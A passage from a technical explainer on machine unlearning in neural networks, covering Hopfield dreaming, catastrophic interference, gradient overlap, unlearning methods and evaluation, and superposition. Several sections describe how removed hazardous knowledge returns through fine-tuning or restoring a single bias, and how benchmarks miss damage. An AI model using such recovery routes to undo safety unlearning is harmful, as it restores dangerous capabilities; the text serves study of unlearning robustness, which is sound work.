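Takeuchi and colleagues studied a version that skips the settling. It subtracts the average correlations between neurons in a network running at high temperature, where the neurons update with a lot of randomness. The capacity depends on the strength of the subtraction, ε, and the inverse of the temperature, γ. With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, they estimate a capacity of 0.272, about twice the Hebbian limit. The best settings, which form a narrow crescent when plotted, reach about 0.4. For small γ, the best strength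 is roughly 1/γ − 2 − α, where α is the load, so a hotter network needs a stronger subtraction.

The subtraction weakens the memories as well as the crosstalk. According to an earlier estimate by Nokura, which Takeuchi and colleagues compare with their own, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.4 reduce the signal from 1 to 0.67 at a load of 0.2. But the standard deviation of the noise falls by a larger proportion, from 0.45 to 0.21, so recall improves. The capacities come from the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not a mathematical proof, and from an approximation that is most accurate at high temperature. Takeuchi and colleagues also ran simulations with up to 5,000 neurons, starting from the stored pattern. These tested whether a memory was stable, but not whether the network could repair a damaged cue.

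A limit on the size of each weight makes the right amount of dreaming easier to find. Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi (2026), in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength*, simulated 200 neurons with and without such a limit. Without the limit, the best number of dreams rose with the load, and too many dreams erased everything. The limited network kept its most recent memories at any load, and about the same number of dreams worked best across a wide range of loads. At high loads, dreaming roughly tripled the number of memories this network kept, from about 0.05 per neuron.

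### Averages that nobody stored

Mixtures of unrelated patterns are errors, but mixtures of similar patterns can be useful. In *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) call such a mixture a prototype. It is a stable state that represents many stored examples, even though it was never stored itself.

Suppose someone stores n noisy copies of one original pattern, each with a fraction p of its values flipped at random, but never the original. Each copy has an overlap of 1 − 2p with the original. Together, their Hebbian terms support the original with a strength of

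n(1 − 2p)².

With 100 copies and 20% of values flipped, the strength is 36, compared with 1 for a pattern stored once.

The copies themselves are less stable. A copy's own term gives it a support of 1, but where it differs from the original, the other copies oppose it with an average strength of (n − 1)(1 − 2p)³. With 20% noise, this exceeds 1 once there are six copies, and the network then tends to change those differences back to match the original.

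McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025), in *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*, stored 100 such copies of each of 20 originals in a network of 256 neurons. These 2,000 patterns make a load of 7.8, far beyond the Hebbian limit. None of the copies was stable, but prototypes were. The limit applies to the number of prototypes, and 20 prototypes make a load of only 0.078.

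A family of examples can also have several averages. Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks*, used a relative of the pseudo-inverse rule and found three kinds of stable average. One kind resembles all the examples equally, another resembles one example more than the rest, and a third resembles all but one. All three resemble the original about equally well, so an evaluator would have to compare the state with each example separately to tell whether a particular one had been left out.

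### Deleting an example, or the average

Suppose a developer wants to delete one of 100 stored copies of a prototype, each with 20% noise. Subtracting that copy's term lowers the strength of the prototype from 36 to 35.64. Given the deleted copy as a cue, the network then returns the prototype, which matches 80% of the copy's values. A network that never stored the copy would do the same, so the match is not a trace of the deleted copy.

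Before the deletion, the weights contained the copy's peculiarities even though the network could not recall them. The dreaming formula needs only the Hebbian weights, not a list of patterns, so anyone with those weights for a network of 1,000 neurons could apply enough dreaming to make all 100 copies stable, peculiarities included. After an exact subtraction, dreaming would bring back only the other 99. Failure to recall a pattern is therefore weak evidence that the weights no longer hold it.

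A developer might regard the 80% match as a failure and keep subtracting the copy until the match disappears. Each subtraction lowers the prototype's support by 0.6 wherever the prototype agrees with the copy, so the prototype would become unstable after about 60 subtractions, although the correct number was one. The network relied on that prototype for whatever it could recall of the other 99 copies.

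Removing the average directly also harms the whole family. Subtracting the prototype's full strength of 36 lowers average support from about 22 to 0.8 at the neurons where a copy agrees with the prototype. Support varies between neurons with a standard deviation of about 2.9, so about 39% of those neurons would flip at the first step, compared with almost none before the subtraction. A family of only three copies depends less on its average, because each copy has its own stable state.

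Agliari and colleagues found that a moderate amount of dreaming separates different families while keeping their averages, and that more dreaming separates the members of each family. Long dreaming can therefore remove an average without deleting any of the examples behind it, which is the opposite of what a developer needs to delete one example and keep the general knowledge.

### From Hopfield networks to language models

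Some of these results are proved and others are estimates. *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (2025) credits Amit and colleagues with discovering the equal mixtures and two later works with establishing them rigorously. The effect of subtracting a Hebbian term follows from simple algebra. The formula for a prototype's strength assumes many copies with independent errors, and simulations support it. The capacities calculated with the replica method remain unproved.

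Language models do not settle into stable states, so these results do not strictly apply to them, and a mixture or prototype has no exact counterpart in them. A language model that confidently combines two people's biographies resembles a network that recalls "Walter, grey", but the cause may be different.

Image generators provide closer evidence. Pham trained diffusion models on image sets of increasing size. These models turn random noise into a picture through many small corrections. Models trained on few images reproduced them, while models trained on many produced new ones. At intermediate sizes, some pictures kept recurring although they matched no training image. Pham identifies these as spurious states, and their share rose and then fell as the training set grew. The experiments show that something like a spurious state can arise in a modern network trained by gradient descent, but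 they did not test deletion.

By analogy, removing one of a hundred similar papers from a language model should leave the content it shared with the others. Continuing until the model can no longer produce that shared content should damage its knowledge of the other ninety-nine. A developer can distinguish the two cases by asking what a model trained without that paper would know.

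## Catastrophic interference: how forgetting one thing damages its neighbours

Language models learn by gradient descent, which doesn't store each memory in a separate part of the weights that a developer could subtract. To remove something, the developer has to train the network further, and training a network on one thing can ruin its knowledge of others. Psychologists noticed this in the 1980s while teaching networks new facts. The same mechanism determines which knowledge an unlearning method damages.

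### Sums that a network forgot

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network to add. As French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, the network first learned the 17 sums that contain a one, such as 1 + 5 and 7 + 1, and then the 17 sums that contain a two. Within five rounds of training on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth. People forget more gradually, as in a 1959 experiment where volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables.

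According to *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989), the network had 28 input neurons, 50 hidden neurons and 24 output neurons. Each digit switched on three adjacent input neurons, and consecutive digits shared two of the three. Another active neuron marked the operation. The sums 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 shared six of their seven active inputs, an overlap of 0.86, but needed different answers.

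When Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment with 16 sums in each set, the network's average number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos, and to 2.8 after five. They scored leniently, counting an answer as correct if the network's output was closer to it than to any other answer.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in networks that studied a series of items and then had to recognise them. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. More training did not steadily improve their ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes worsened it. According to French's review, Ratcliff tested several kinds of network and inputs of different sizes, so the effect was not limited to arithmetic.

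Hetherington and Seidenberg then tested whether the network had really forgotten the sums. After it had learned the twos, they trained it on a mixture of ones and threes. The threes were new to it, and a control experiment showed that the two sets were equally hard to learn. Within five passes the score on the ones rose from 12.5% to 97.5%, but the network did about as well on the threes, so this result alone is not evidence of a trace. Over the first 25 passes, however, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones. This advantage of relearning over first-time learning is called savings, and it means that the weights still held something about the ones. According to French's review, later experiments found that some forgetting is more complete than this.

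### Overlap between internal representations

*Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1991) argues that catastrophic forgetting results directly from overlap between the hidden-layer activations for different inputs. Training changes the weights leading out of a hidden neuron in proportion to that neuron's activation. A change made for one input therefore alters the output for other inputs that activate the same neurons, but has almost no effect on the output for inputs that activate different ones.

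French tested this on a network with three layers of eight neurons. It learned eleven associations, then a twelfth, and he counted how many training cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. The ordinary network needed 330 on average. He then added a step that, for each input, made the most active hidden neuron slightly more active and the others slightly less active, which reduced the overlap. Relearning took 81 cycles with this step, or 53 if it favoured the two most active neurons. With four favoured neurons, overlap was high again and relearning took 326.

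French pointed out that a single new input could disrupt everything such a network had learned, even when it was nowhere near its capacity. Overloading therefore does not explain the forgetting here, although it did in the Hopfield network. Extra practice did not help either, since a network forgot an association as quickly after practising it 1,000 times as after practising it 100 times.

Reducing the overlap can also reduce a network's ability to generalise. A look-up table has no overlap and so no interference, but it cannot generalise, because what it stores about one case has no bearing on any other. French expected his networks to lose some ability to generalise for the same reason. Overlap also makes unlearning difficult, because the sharing that let a model learn virology efficiently connects the dangerous parts of the subject to the ordinary ones.

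Pretraining can also prevent catastrophic interference, at least during learning. French's review describes work by McRae and Hetherington, who first trained networks on random samples from a highly regular domain. Later learning then caused no catastrophic interference, because new examples resembled old ones and called for similar answers. Unlearning doesn't have this benefit, because the model must give a wrong answer, or none, to an input that closely resembles others it must still answer correctly.

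### The damage from one training step

The size of the damage follows from the gradients. Write g_F for the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_R for the gradient of the loss on the retain set. Each is a list with one number per weight. One step of gradient ascent with step size η adds η · g_F to the weights. If the step is small, the retained loss changes by the change in each weight times the rate at which the retained loss responds to that weight, added up over all the weights:

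change in retained loss ≈ η · (g_F · g_R).

The term in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive, forgetting damages the retained knowledge. If it is zero, the step does not change the retained loss to this level of accuracy, and if it is negative, the retained loss falls.

In a single layer, the gradient for one token is the activation entering the layer multiplied by the error signal coming back from the output. The inner product of two gradients is therefore the inner product of their activations times the inner product of their error signals. French's account covers the first factor, but two inputs with identical activations still do not interfere if their error signals are orthogonal.

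*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) uses the formula to predict which data a step will harm most, and recomputes it at every step because it holds only for small changes. The formula also ignores curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. If a model fits the retained data perfectly, g_R is zero and the formula predicts no damage from the first step, although a real step may do some.

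### Which facts are neighbours

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared the weight changes that would make a model forget different facts. The change for "The capital of France is Paris" weakened "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much as it weakened the fact about France. Most ways of making "Paris" less likely, such as weakening the idea of a capital city, also affect the fact about Spain. The change did not weaken false statements about capitals in the same way.

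The 84% is the overlap between the two weight changes. It is a prediction from the gradients and does not measure how often the model gave wrong answers about Spain. Sondej and Yang found that the activations for the two facts were very similar, and the error signals somewhat less so. In a single layer, overlaps of 0.95 and 0.88 would produce a combined overlap of about 0.84.

France and Spain are different subjects with the same relation to their capitals. Kim and colleagues studied the opposite case, different facts about the same person. They had a model memorise ten facts about each of 20 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, then used gradient ascent to remove five of the ten. After 60 steps, the model's average probability for the correct answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.31 on the five targeted facts. It had also fallen to 0.62 on the other five facts about the same authors and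 to 0.66 on facts about untargeted authors, so sharing an author made almost no difference. This is perhaps unsurprising with invented biographies, since one fact about a person implies little about the next, but it shows that a list of related topics is a poor guide to what a removal will harm.

Kim and colleagues also tested a forget set containing facts the model did not know. Somebody who asks a company to delete personal information cannot see which details its model memorised, so the request may include others. They added five facts per author that the model had never seen:

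| After 60 steps of gradient ascent | Probability of requested answers the model knew | Probability of answers about retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Forget set of known facts | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Known and unknown facts together | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The unknown facts added a great deal of damage and almost no forgetting. Their gradients had much larger inner products with the gradients of the retained data than the known facts' gradients did. The model has no specific association to weaken for an unknown answer, as it does for a memorised one, so making the answer less likely weakens whatever the model uses to answer questions of that kind. A developer who compiles a forget set from virology papers may also be including unknown facts, and could reduce the damage by first checking which of the papers' contents the model knows.

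### When a step can avoid the damage

A model with two weights can show when it is possible to forget one input without damaging the output for a similar one. The model's output for an input x is w · x, where w is the pair of weights. The input to forget is a = (1, 0) and the input to keep is b = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their overlap, the dot product a · b, is 0.6. The model starts with the right output for both, and the developer wants the output for a to be wrong by 1.

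The gradient of the squared error on a always points along a, so gradient ascent moves the weights in that direction. It needs a small error to start, because the gradient is zero at a perfect fit. Adding (1, 0) to the weights changes the output for a by 1 and the output for b by 0.6. The squared errors are 1 and 0.36, so the error on b is 36% of the error the developer wanted on a.

To leave the output for b unchanged, the step must have an inner product of zero with b. Subtracting the part of a that lies along b gives a − 0.6b = (0.64, −0.48), the same direction that deleted a pattern exactly from the pseudo-inverse Hopfield network. This step changes the output for a by only 0.64, so it has to be scaled up to (1, −0.75) to change that output by 1. The scaled step has length 1.25 and still doesn't affect the output for b. It also makes it harder to recover a by training on b.

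In general, if the overlap is m, the direct step puts a fraction m² of the squared error on b. The step that leaves b unchanged is 1/√(1 − m²) times as long as the direct step.

| Overlap between a and b | Damage to b from the direct step | Length of the step that spares b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 7.09 |

The extra length matters because it can damage the model's outputs for other inputs. The input c = (0, 1) has no overlap with a, so the direct step leaves its output unchanged. But the step that spares b changes the output for c by 0.75, a squared error of 56%.

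A developer who wants to keep both b and c cannot unlearn a without damaging at least one of them, because a = (b − 0.8c)/0.6, so the outputs for b and c fix the output for a. A step that preserves c must leave the second weight unchanged, and to preserve b as well, it must also leave the first weight unchanged. The best compromise is a step of (1, −0.29), which makes a wrong by 1 and leaves a total squared error of 0.22 on b and c.

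The same argument works for any number of weights. Suppose the retained inputs span the space of weights, so every possible step is a weighted sum of them. A safe step has an inner product of zero with each retained input, and therefore with any weighted sum of them, including itself. Only a step of length zero has an inner product of zero with itself. This gives the capacity condition for the linear model. Once the retained inputs span the space of weights, forgetting anything damages something the developer wanted to keep. Before that point, a safe step exists for any input that is not a weighted sum of the retained ones.

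The step gets longer as the number of retained inputs approaches the limit. With random inputs and 1,000 weights, leaving 750 retained inputs unaffected makes the step about twice as long as the direct one, and leaving 990 unaffected makes it about ten times as long.

### From two weights to a language model

In a deep network, gradients take the place of the inputs. In *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that a small update leaves the loss on every retained example unchanged, to first order, exactly when the update is orthogonal to the gradients of all those examples. (Their measure of angle accounts for the optimiser, which scales the change in each weight differently.) Their method removes from each forgetting step the part that lies in the span of the retained gradients. If the whole step lies in that span, the method removes all of it and the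 model forgets nothing.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, apply the idea to activations. They leave the original weights alone and insert into some layers a small extra matrix that at first passes activations through unchanged. They then alter the matrix only in directions that the retained text hardly uses. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, 4,096 independent activations from retained text are enough to leave no direction unused, and a retain set has far more tokens than that. They therefore accept directions in which the retained activations are small but not zero. A stricter threshold protects the retained text better but leaves fewer directions for forgetting. If the forget-set activations have no component in the permitted directions, no update of this kind can change them. This is the capacity condition applied to a single layer.

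A whole model has billions of weights, which leaves much more room for a safe step than one layer does. But every token the model should still predict adds another gradient to avoid, and a large model learned from far more tokens than it has weights. Whether a safe step exists depends on how similar these gradients are, not just on how many there are, because a thousand nearly identical gradients restrict the step little more than one does.

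### Remedies and what they protect

Developers have three main ways to limit the damage, and each uses a sample of what the model should keep.

Rehearsal is the oldest remedy for interference. French noted that a network retains old information if it keeps training on it, and the retain term in most unlearning methods applies the same idea to language models. In the two-weight model, rehearsing b while forcing a to stay wrong leads to the step (1, −0.75). This leaves b unchanged but harms c, because c was not in the rehearsed sample. Sondej and Yang also found that rehearsal takes a lot of computation in practice, since a few bad steps can undo what a large amount of pretraining achieved.

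Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, introduced in 2017, penalises changes to important weights, estimating each weight's importance from the average squared gradient on the old data. This can discourage changes to two weights that would cancel each other's effect on the old data. In the two-weight model, only the first weight affects a, so it has to change by 1. Changing the second weight by −0.75 would cancel the effect on b, but the penalty discourages this because b depends even more on the second weight than on the first. Training therefore takes the direct step, which does the full 36% damage to b.

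Sondej and Yang tried a stricter version on the fact about France, blocking changes to weights that mattered for a control fact, the capital of Italy. This still allowed some damage to the Spanish fact, because the weights that mattered for Italy were not quite the ones that mattered for Spain. This damage was 33% of the effect on a reworded version of the French fact. Blocking entire rows and columns of the weight matrices reduced the figure to 5%.

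Projection accounts for combinations of weights, but Zhou and colleagues only estimate the span of the retained gradients, using a small batch of retained text and selected parts of the model. They added projection to SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimisation, and judged the result by extraction strength, which measures how little of a passage a model needs before it can complete the rest. Forgetting improved by up to 62% and retention by up to 31%. The gain was much smaller on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, where accuracy on the WMDP questions fell by a further 0.36%, with no loss on MMLU.

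Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, doesn't need a list of things to protect. It assumes that what many texts have in common is irrelevant to the fact being removed. It finds the most common directions in a layer's activations and error signals, removes them, and computes the weight change from what remains. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, this should remove the general idea of a capital city from the calculation and leave something specific to France.

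Sondej and Yang tested CIR on 144 biology and 203 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, stopping each run once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then fine-tuned the model on other facts from the same field to see how much of the removed knowledge returned. After this attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy was more than 30 times that of the best earlier method, with a thirtieth of the disruption to the Wikipedia text. In 50 separate runs, they measured disruption by the loss on a retain set of ordinary text from the same field. The attack reversed only the forgetting that took place after this loss had risen by 0.1%. They explain that careless removal breaks general concepts that also appear in the attacker's texts, so training on those texts repairs the concepts and brings back the removed facts.

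If that is right, collateral damage and traces often have the same cause, and a more selective method would reduce both. This conclusion is tentative because Sondej and Yang chose the 0.1% mark by trial and error to fit their runs. They also compared CIR with earlier methods by measuring disruption on Wikipedia text, and a model can still perform well on that text after losing ordinary biology knowledge.

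### Damage in the same field

Ataee and Triantafillou measured that kind of loss with their TRIAGE evaluation framework, which tests forget, adjacent and general text separately. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and compared its perplexity before and after. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

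| Method | Perplexity on forget text, multiplied by about | On adjacent text | On general text | Relative loss of accuracy on WMDP | On adjacent MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 10⁴ | 10² | 1.0 | 48% | 28% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 10³¹ | 10³⁰ | 1.1 | 29% | 16% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 10³¹ | 10²⁸ | 1.0 | 9% | 7% |
| Gradient ascent | 10⁷² | 10⁷⁰ | 10³ | 55% | 57% |

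RMU was the best of the four methods at separating the target from related material, but it still raised the model's perplexity on ordinary biology and computing text about a hundredfold, though it did not affect general text. This damage is expected from overlap, because RMU pushes the activations on forget-set text towards a random point, and adjacent text has similar activations, so some of those move too.

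Direct preference optimisation trains a model to prefer a substitute answer to the original one. After unlearning with this method, the model assigned almost no probability to ordinary biology text, yet it lost only 7% of its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same subjects. Picking the right answer from four options is evidently much easier for a model than writing it.

Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning changed the models' average squared gradients. RMU changed them by 7.1% on forget text, 6.0% on adjacent text and 0.2% on general text. Across the twelve methods, however, selectivity by this measure had almost no correlation with selectivity in accuracy, so it cannot replace a test of what the model knows. RMU's effect on the gradients also varied by model. It hardly changed them in Qwen3-32B, a larger model, and in Zephyr-7B it changed them more on adjacent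 text than on forget text.

They then fine-tuned the unlearned Llama models on 50 documents from the forget set. The RMU model's accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by 27 percentage points, nearly as much as it had lost in unlearning. Models ruined by gradient ascent and two other methods regained about one point at most. A low recovery can therefore mean that the model is too damaged to learn from a small amount of text, rather than that the knowledge is gone. Because the experiment included no model that had never learned the material, it doesn't show how much of the RMU model's 27-point gain came from traces of the original knowledge and how much from the 50 documents.

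### Searching for holes

TRIAGE tests subjects chosen in advance, whereas Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for the damage in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They defined a knowledge hole as a valid question, with an answer outside the forget set, that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. They looked for holes near the target by having a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the forget set. To find others, they used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

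They examined the version of Zephyr-7B released by RMU's creators. On the keyword questions, it averaged a grade of 4.5, compared with 7.8 for the original model, and 45.7% of its answers received the lowest grade, which usually meant gibberish or an unfinished reply. It could not coherently answer a question about how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. On the questions from the search, 98.7% of its answers received the lowest grade. Its MMLU score, however, had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

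The 98.7% shows that a search can find questions that the model answers very badly. It doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the search kept only questions that had already produced very bad answers. The keyword questions are a fairer sample of the neighbourhood, but only 105 were left after filtering.

Ko and colleagues then tried to repair a model that had unlearned answers about drugs and weapons through LLMU, a method that combines gradient ascent, training on retained data and training on mismatched answers. After the removal, none of its answers to the forget-set prompts was harmful. They fine-tuned it on the harmless questions it had failed:

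| Model | Harmful answers to forget-set prompts | Average grade on keyword questions | Lowest grades in a new search |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 0% | 3.5 | 89% |
| Repaired by ordinary training | 10% | 7.5 | 66% |
| Repaired by matching the original model's probabilities | 90% | 7.2 | 15% |

The repair that closed the most holes also brought back nearly all the harmful behaviour, even though Ko and colleagues had filtered out questions that overlapped with the forget set. Most of the removed knowledge must still have been in the weights, and repairing its neighbours was enough to restore it.

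They also tried to prevent the holes by putting the failed questions into the retain set, repeating the unlearning from the start, then searching for new holes and adding those in turn. The harmful answers stayed at zero over three rounds. The average grade on the keyword questions went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7, and each new search still found questions on which about nine answers in ten received the lowest grade. In the two-weight model, protecting b moved the damage to c, and something similar may be happening here. But three rounds with one method and a retain set of 817 examples cannot show that the holes are unavoidable. A larger retain set or a more selective method might leave fewer.

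### When a general benchmark misses the damage

Overlap concentrates the damage in capabilities close to the target, and a general benchmark has few questions on these. If 2% of a benchmark's questions come from the damaged field, and the model's accuracy on them falls from 75% to 25%, the same as guessing, the overall score falls by only one percentage point.

Even when a test covers the right field, its question format can hide damage, as it did for direct preference optimisation. A low score before unlearning can also hide damage, because the score has less room to drop. Zephyr-7B answered only 52.5% of the adjacent biology questions correctly before unlearning, about twice the score from guessing, while Llama-3.1-8B answered 77.5%.

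A benchmark is also a poor test if it served as the retain set. Ko and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as the retained data for LLMU. The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 56.0% to 60.7% after unlearning, while its grades on harmless questions near the target fell by half.

General benchmarks detect a model that has collapsed. In the TRIAGE experiments, the methods that changed the model's internals most on general text also caused large losses of general accuracy. To detect narrower damage, an evaluator needs questions from the target's field that the original model answers well. The questions should require written answers and must not have been used in the unlearning.

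## Two features on one direction: a small network that hides instead of deleting

When a network stores two features in opposite directions along a single axis, erasing that axis to remove one feature also removes the other. Training the network to stop reporting the first feature spares the second, but it can leave the first in the weights, where a small change brings much of it back. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri measured both effects in *Hidden, Not Deleted* (2026), using a network small enough to trace every feature. They also found that the unwanted feature could fade while they trained only the network's other outputs.

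### More features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, so that a stronger feature moves the activations further in that direction. A layer with 1,000 activations can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls this superposition and shows that small networks learn it when most features are absent from most inputs.

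In the simplest example, a network stores two features, A and B, in one number h, the strength of A minus the strength of B. It outputs ReLU(h) for A and ReLU(−h) for B, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Input | Stored number h | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at strength 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B at strength 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
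| A at 0.6 and B at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly unless both features are present, in which case they partly cancel. If each occurs independently in 10% of inputs, both occur in only 1%. Elhage and colleagues found that networks readily form such opposite pairs, especially from features that never occur together.

Large language models also seem to rely on superposition, according to *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), but it is less clear how often they store two features as exact opposites. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes many nearly opposite pairs in GPT-2 and Gemma, found with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. But sparse autoencoders often allow only positive values, and *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains that they may then split a single variable into a positive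 half and a negative half. An opposite pair may therefore be one feature counted twice.

### What a linear edit must cost

Suppose a developer wants to multiply a layer's activations by a matrix P that keeps A and removes B. Let u and v be unit vectors in the directions of A and B, and let ρ = u·v be their overlap, which is −1 if they are opposites. Then P must satisfy Pu = u and Pv = 0.

Samanta and colleagues split u into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

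u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) · s,

where s has length 1. Applying P to both sides eliminates the first term, because Pv = 0, and leaves u = √(1 − ρ²) · Ps. Therefore

Ps = u / √(1 − ρ²).

P stretches s from length 1 to length 1/√(1 − ρ²), and it stretches any other feature's component along s by the same factor. An overlap of 0.6 gives a factor of 1.25, which is also how much longer the safe step was in the two-weight model. The factor grows without limit as the overlap approaches 1 or −1. At exactly 1 or −1, u is v or −v, so removing B also removes A and no suitable matrix exists.

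Accepting some error doesn't help much when the overlap is nearly complete. If P changes A by at most δ, leaves at most ε of B and amplifies nothing by more than a factor of K, then

δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²).

With an overlap of 0.99 and amplification limited to 2, completely removing B changes A by at least 72% of its length. When A and B are exact opposites, the right-hand side is 1 for any K, so removing 70% of B changes A by at least 70%.

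The best-known method of linear concept erasure is LEACE (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). It edits activations so that no linear classifier, which scores an input by a weighted sum of its activations, can predict a concept with lower average loss than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when the edited activations have the same average for inputs with and without the concept. Among the edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the one with the smallest average squared change. Its guarantee does not cover other concepts, so the bound does not contradict it.

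*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds such a protection with SPLICE, a method that removes one concept while preserving the activations' covariance with another, provided the two do not share a direction. Holstege and colleagues used it on Llama models to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit increase in the factual score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. That factor fell to 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLICE. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLICE raised it from 15.7 to 24.3, so the method does not always preserve the protected concept's effect. They also warn that SPLICE can distort activations and sometimes fails in middle layers.

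### Removing B's direction or silencing its output

The network in *Hidden, Not Deleted* has an encoder, a matrix that compresses 16 features into four numbers, and a decoder that reconstructs all 16 features from them. For each output, the decoder takes a weighted sum of the four numbers, adds a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. Samanta and colleagues gave features A and B exactly opposite directions in the encoder, then froze the encoder so that training could change only the decoder.

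They measured detection of B by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random input containing B scores higher than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so shrinking them all by the same factor does not change it.

To silence B, they added a penalty on the square of its output to the ordinary reconstruction loss and trained for 5,000 steps. The table shows the mean squared errors, averaged over 30 networks, for this method and for removing B's direction from the four stored numbers.

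| Change to the network | Detection of B (AUROC) | Error on A | Average error on the 15 features other than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.020 | 0.0228 |
| Remove B's direction | 0.499 | 0.046 | 0.0276 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.0270 |
| Divide B's output by 17 | 0.853 | 0.020 | 0.0228 |
| Train B's output to be silent | 0.504 | 0.020 | 0.0228 |

Removing the direction reduced detection of B to chance and more than doubled the error on A. A network that always reported A as absent would have an expected error of about 0.041, so the edited network kept no useful information about A. About a third of the total damage fell on A, and the rest was spread across the other 14 features because they had also used that direction.

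Silencing B's output didn't affect A, because each output has its own weights and bias. With the encoder frozen, the penalty on B can change only B's weights and bias.

If the network was already reconstructing B as well as it could, the best response to this penalty is to divide B's output by 17. That would have made the output small without affecting detection. Training went further and pushed most of B's outputs to exactly zero.

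### Restoring one number

Samanta and colleagues then changed one number in each silenced network, replacing B's bias with the value saved before silencing. Across 100 networks, average AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. With a threshold chosen to give a false alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B.

Suppose silencing lowered B's bias to −1. An input contributes +0.4 to B's score if it contains B and −0.4 if it contains A. The two scores are −0.6 and −1.4, and ReLU turns both into zero. Raising the bias to 0 changes the scores to 0.4 and −0.4, so only the input containing B produces an output. The bias cannot change which score is higher, so raising it recovers B only if the weights still score inputs containing B above those containing A.

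In all 100 networks, B still raised its own score before ReLU. The frozen encoder guaranteed that B would still affect the four stored numbers, but the weights leading to its output could have ended up with the wrong sign. Restoring those weights along with the bias brought back the original output exactly. Samanta and colleagues do not present this as a practical attack, because it requires a saved copy of the old values.

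They also tried removing the minus sign from negative scores instead of applying ReLU. In the example, this gives 0.6 for the input with B and 1.4 for the input with A, so the input with A wrongly scores higher. Detection fell to 0.159, far below chance. An evaluator who tested only inputs containing B would see the network's output rise and might conclude that it could detect B again. A test of recovery therefore also needs inputs that lack the removed feature.

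Samanta and colleagues tested 15 overlaps from −1 to 0, and restoring the bias worked about equally well at all of them. The shared direction explains why removing B harms A, but the network can hide B without a shared direction.

Other designs gave different results:

- With GELU, a smooth function that does not cut off sharply at zero, silencing reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but AUROC stayed at 0.851. The output was nearly silent and still ranked inputs as well as before.
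- In a network with an extra trainable layer, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before silencing. Restoring the output weights too brought it to 0.688. The extra layer had changed, and neither repair could undo that.
- In 30 networks that had learned their own encoders, restoring the bias raised AUROC from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 originally.

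Networks that learn their own encoders only sometimes form opposite pairs. Features A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 networks when the features occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together.

### How training the other outputs weakens B

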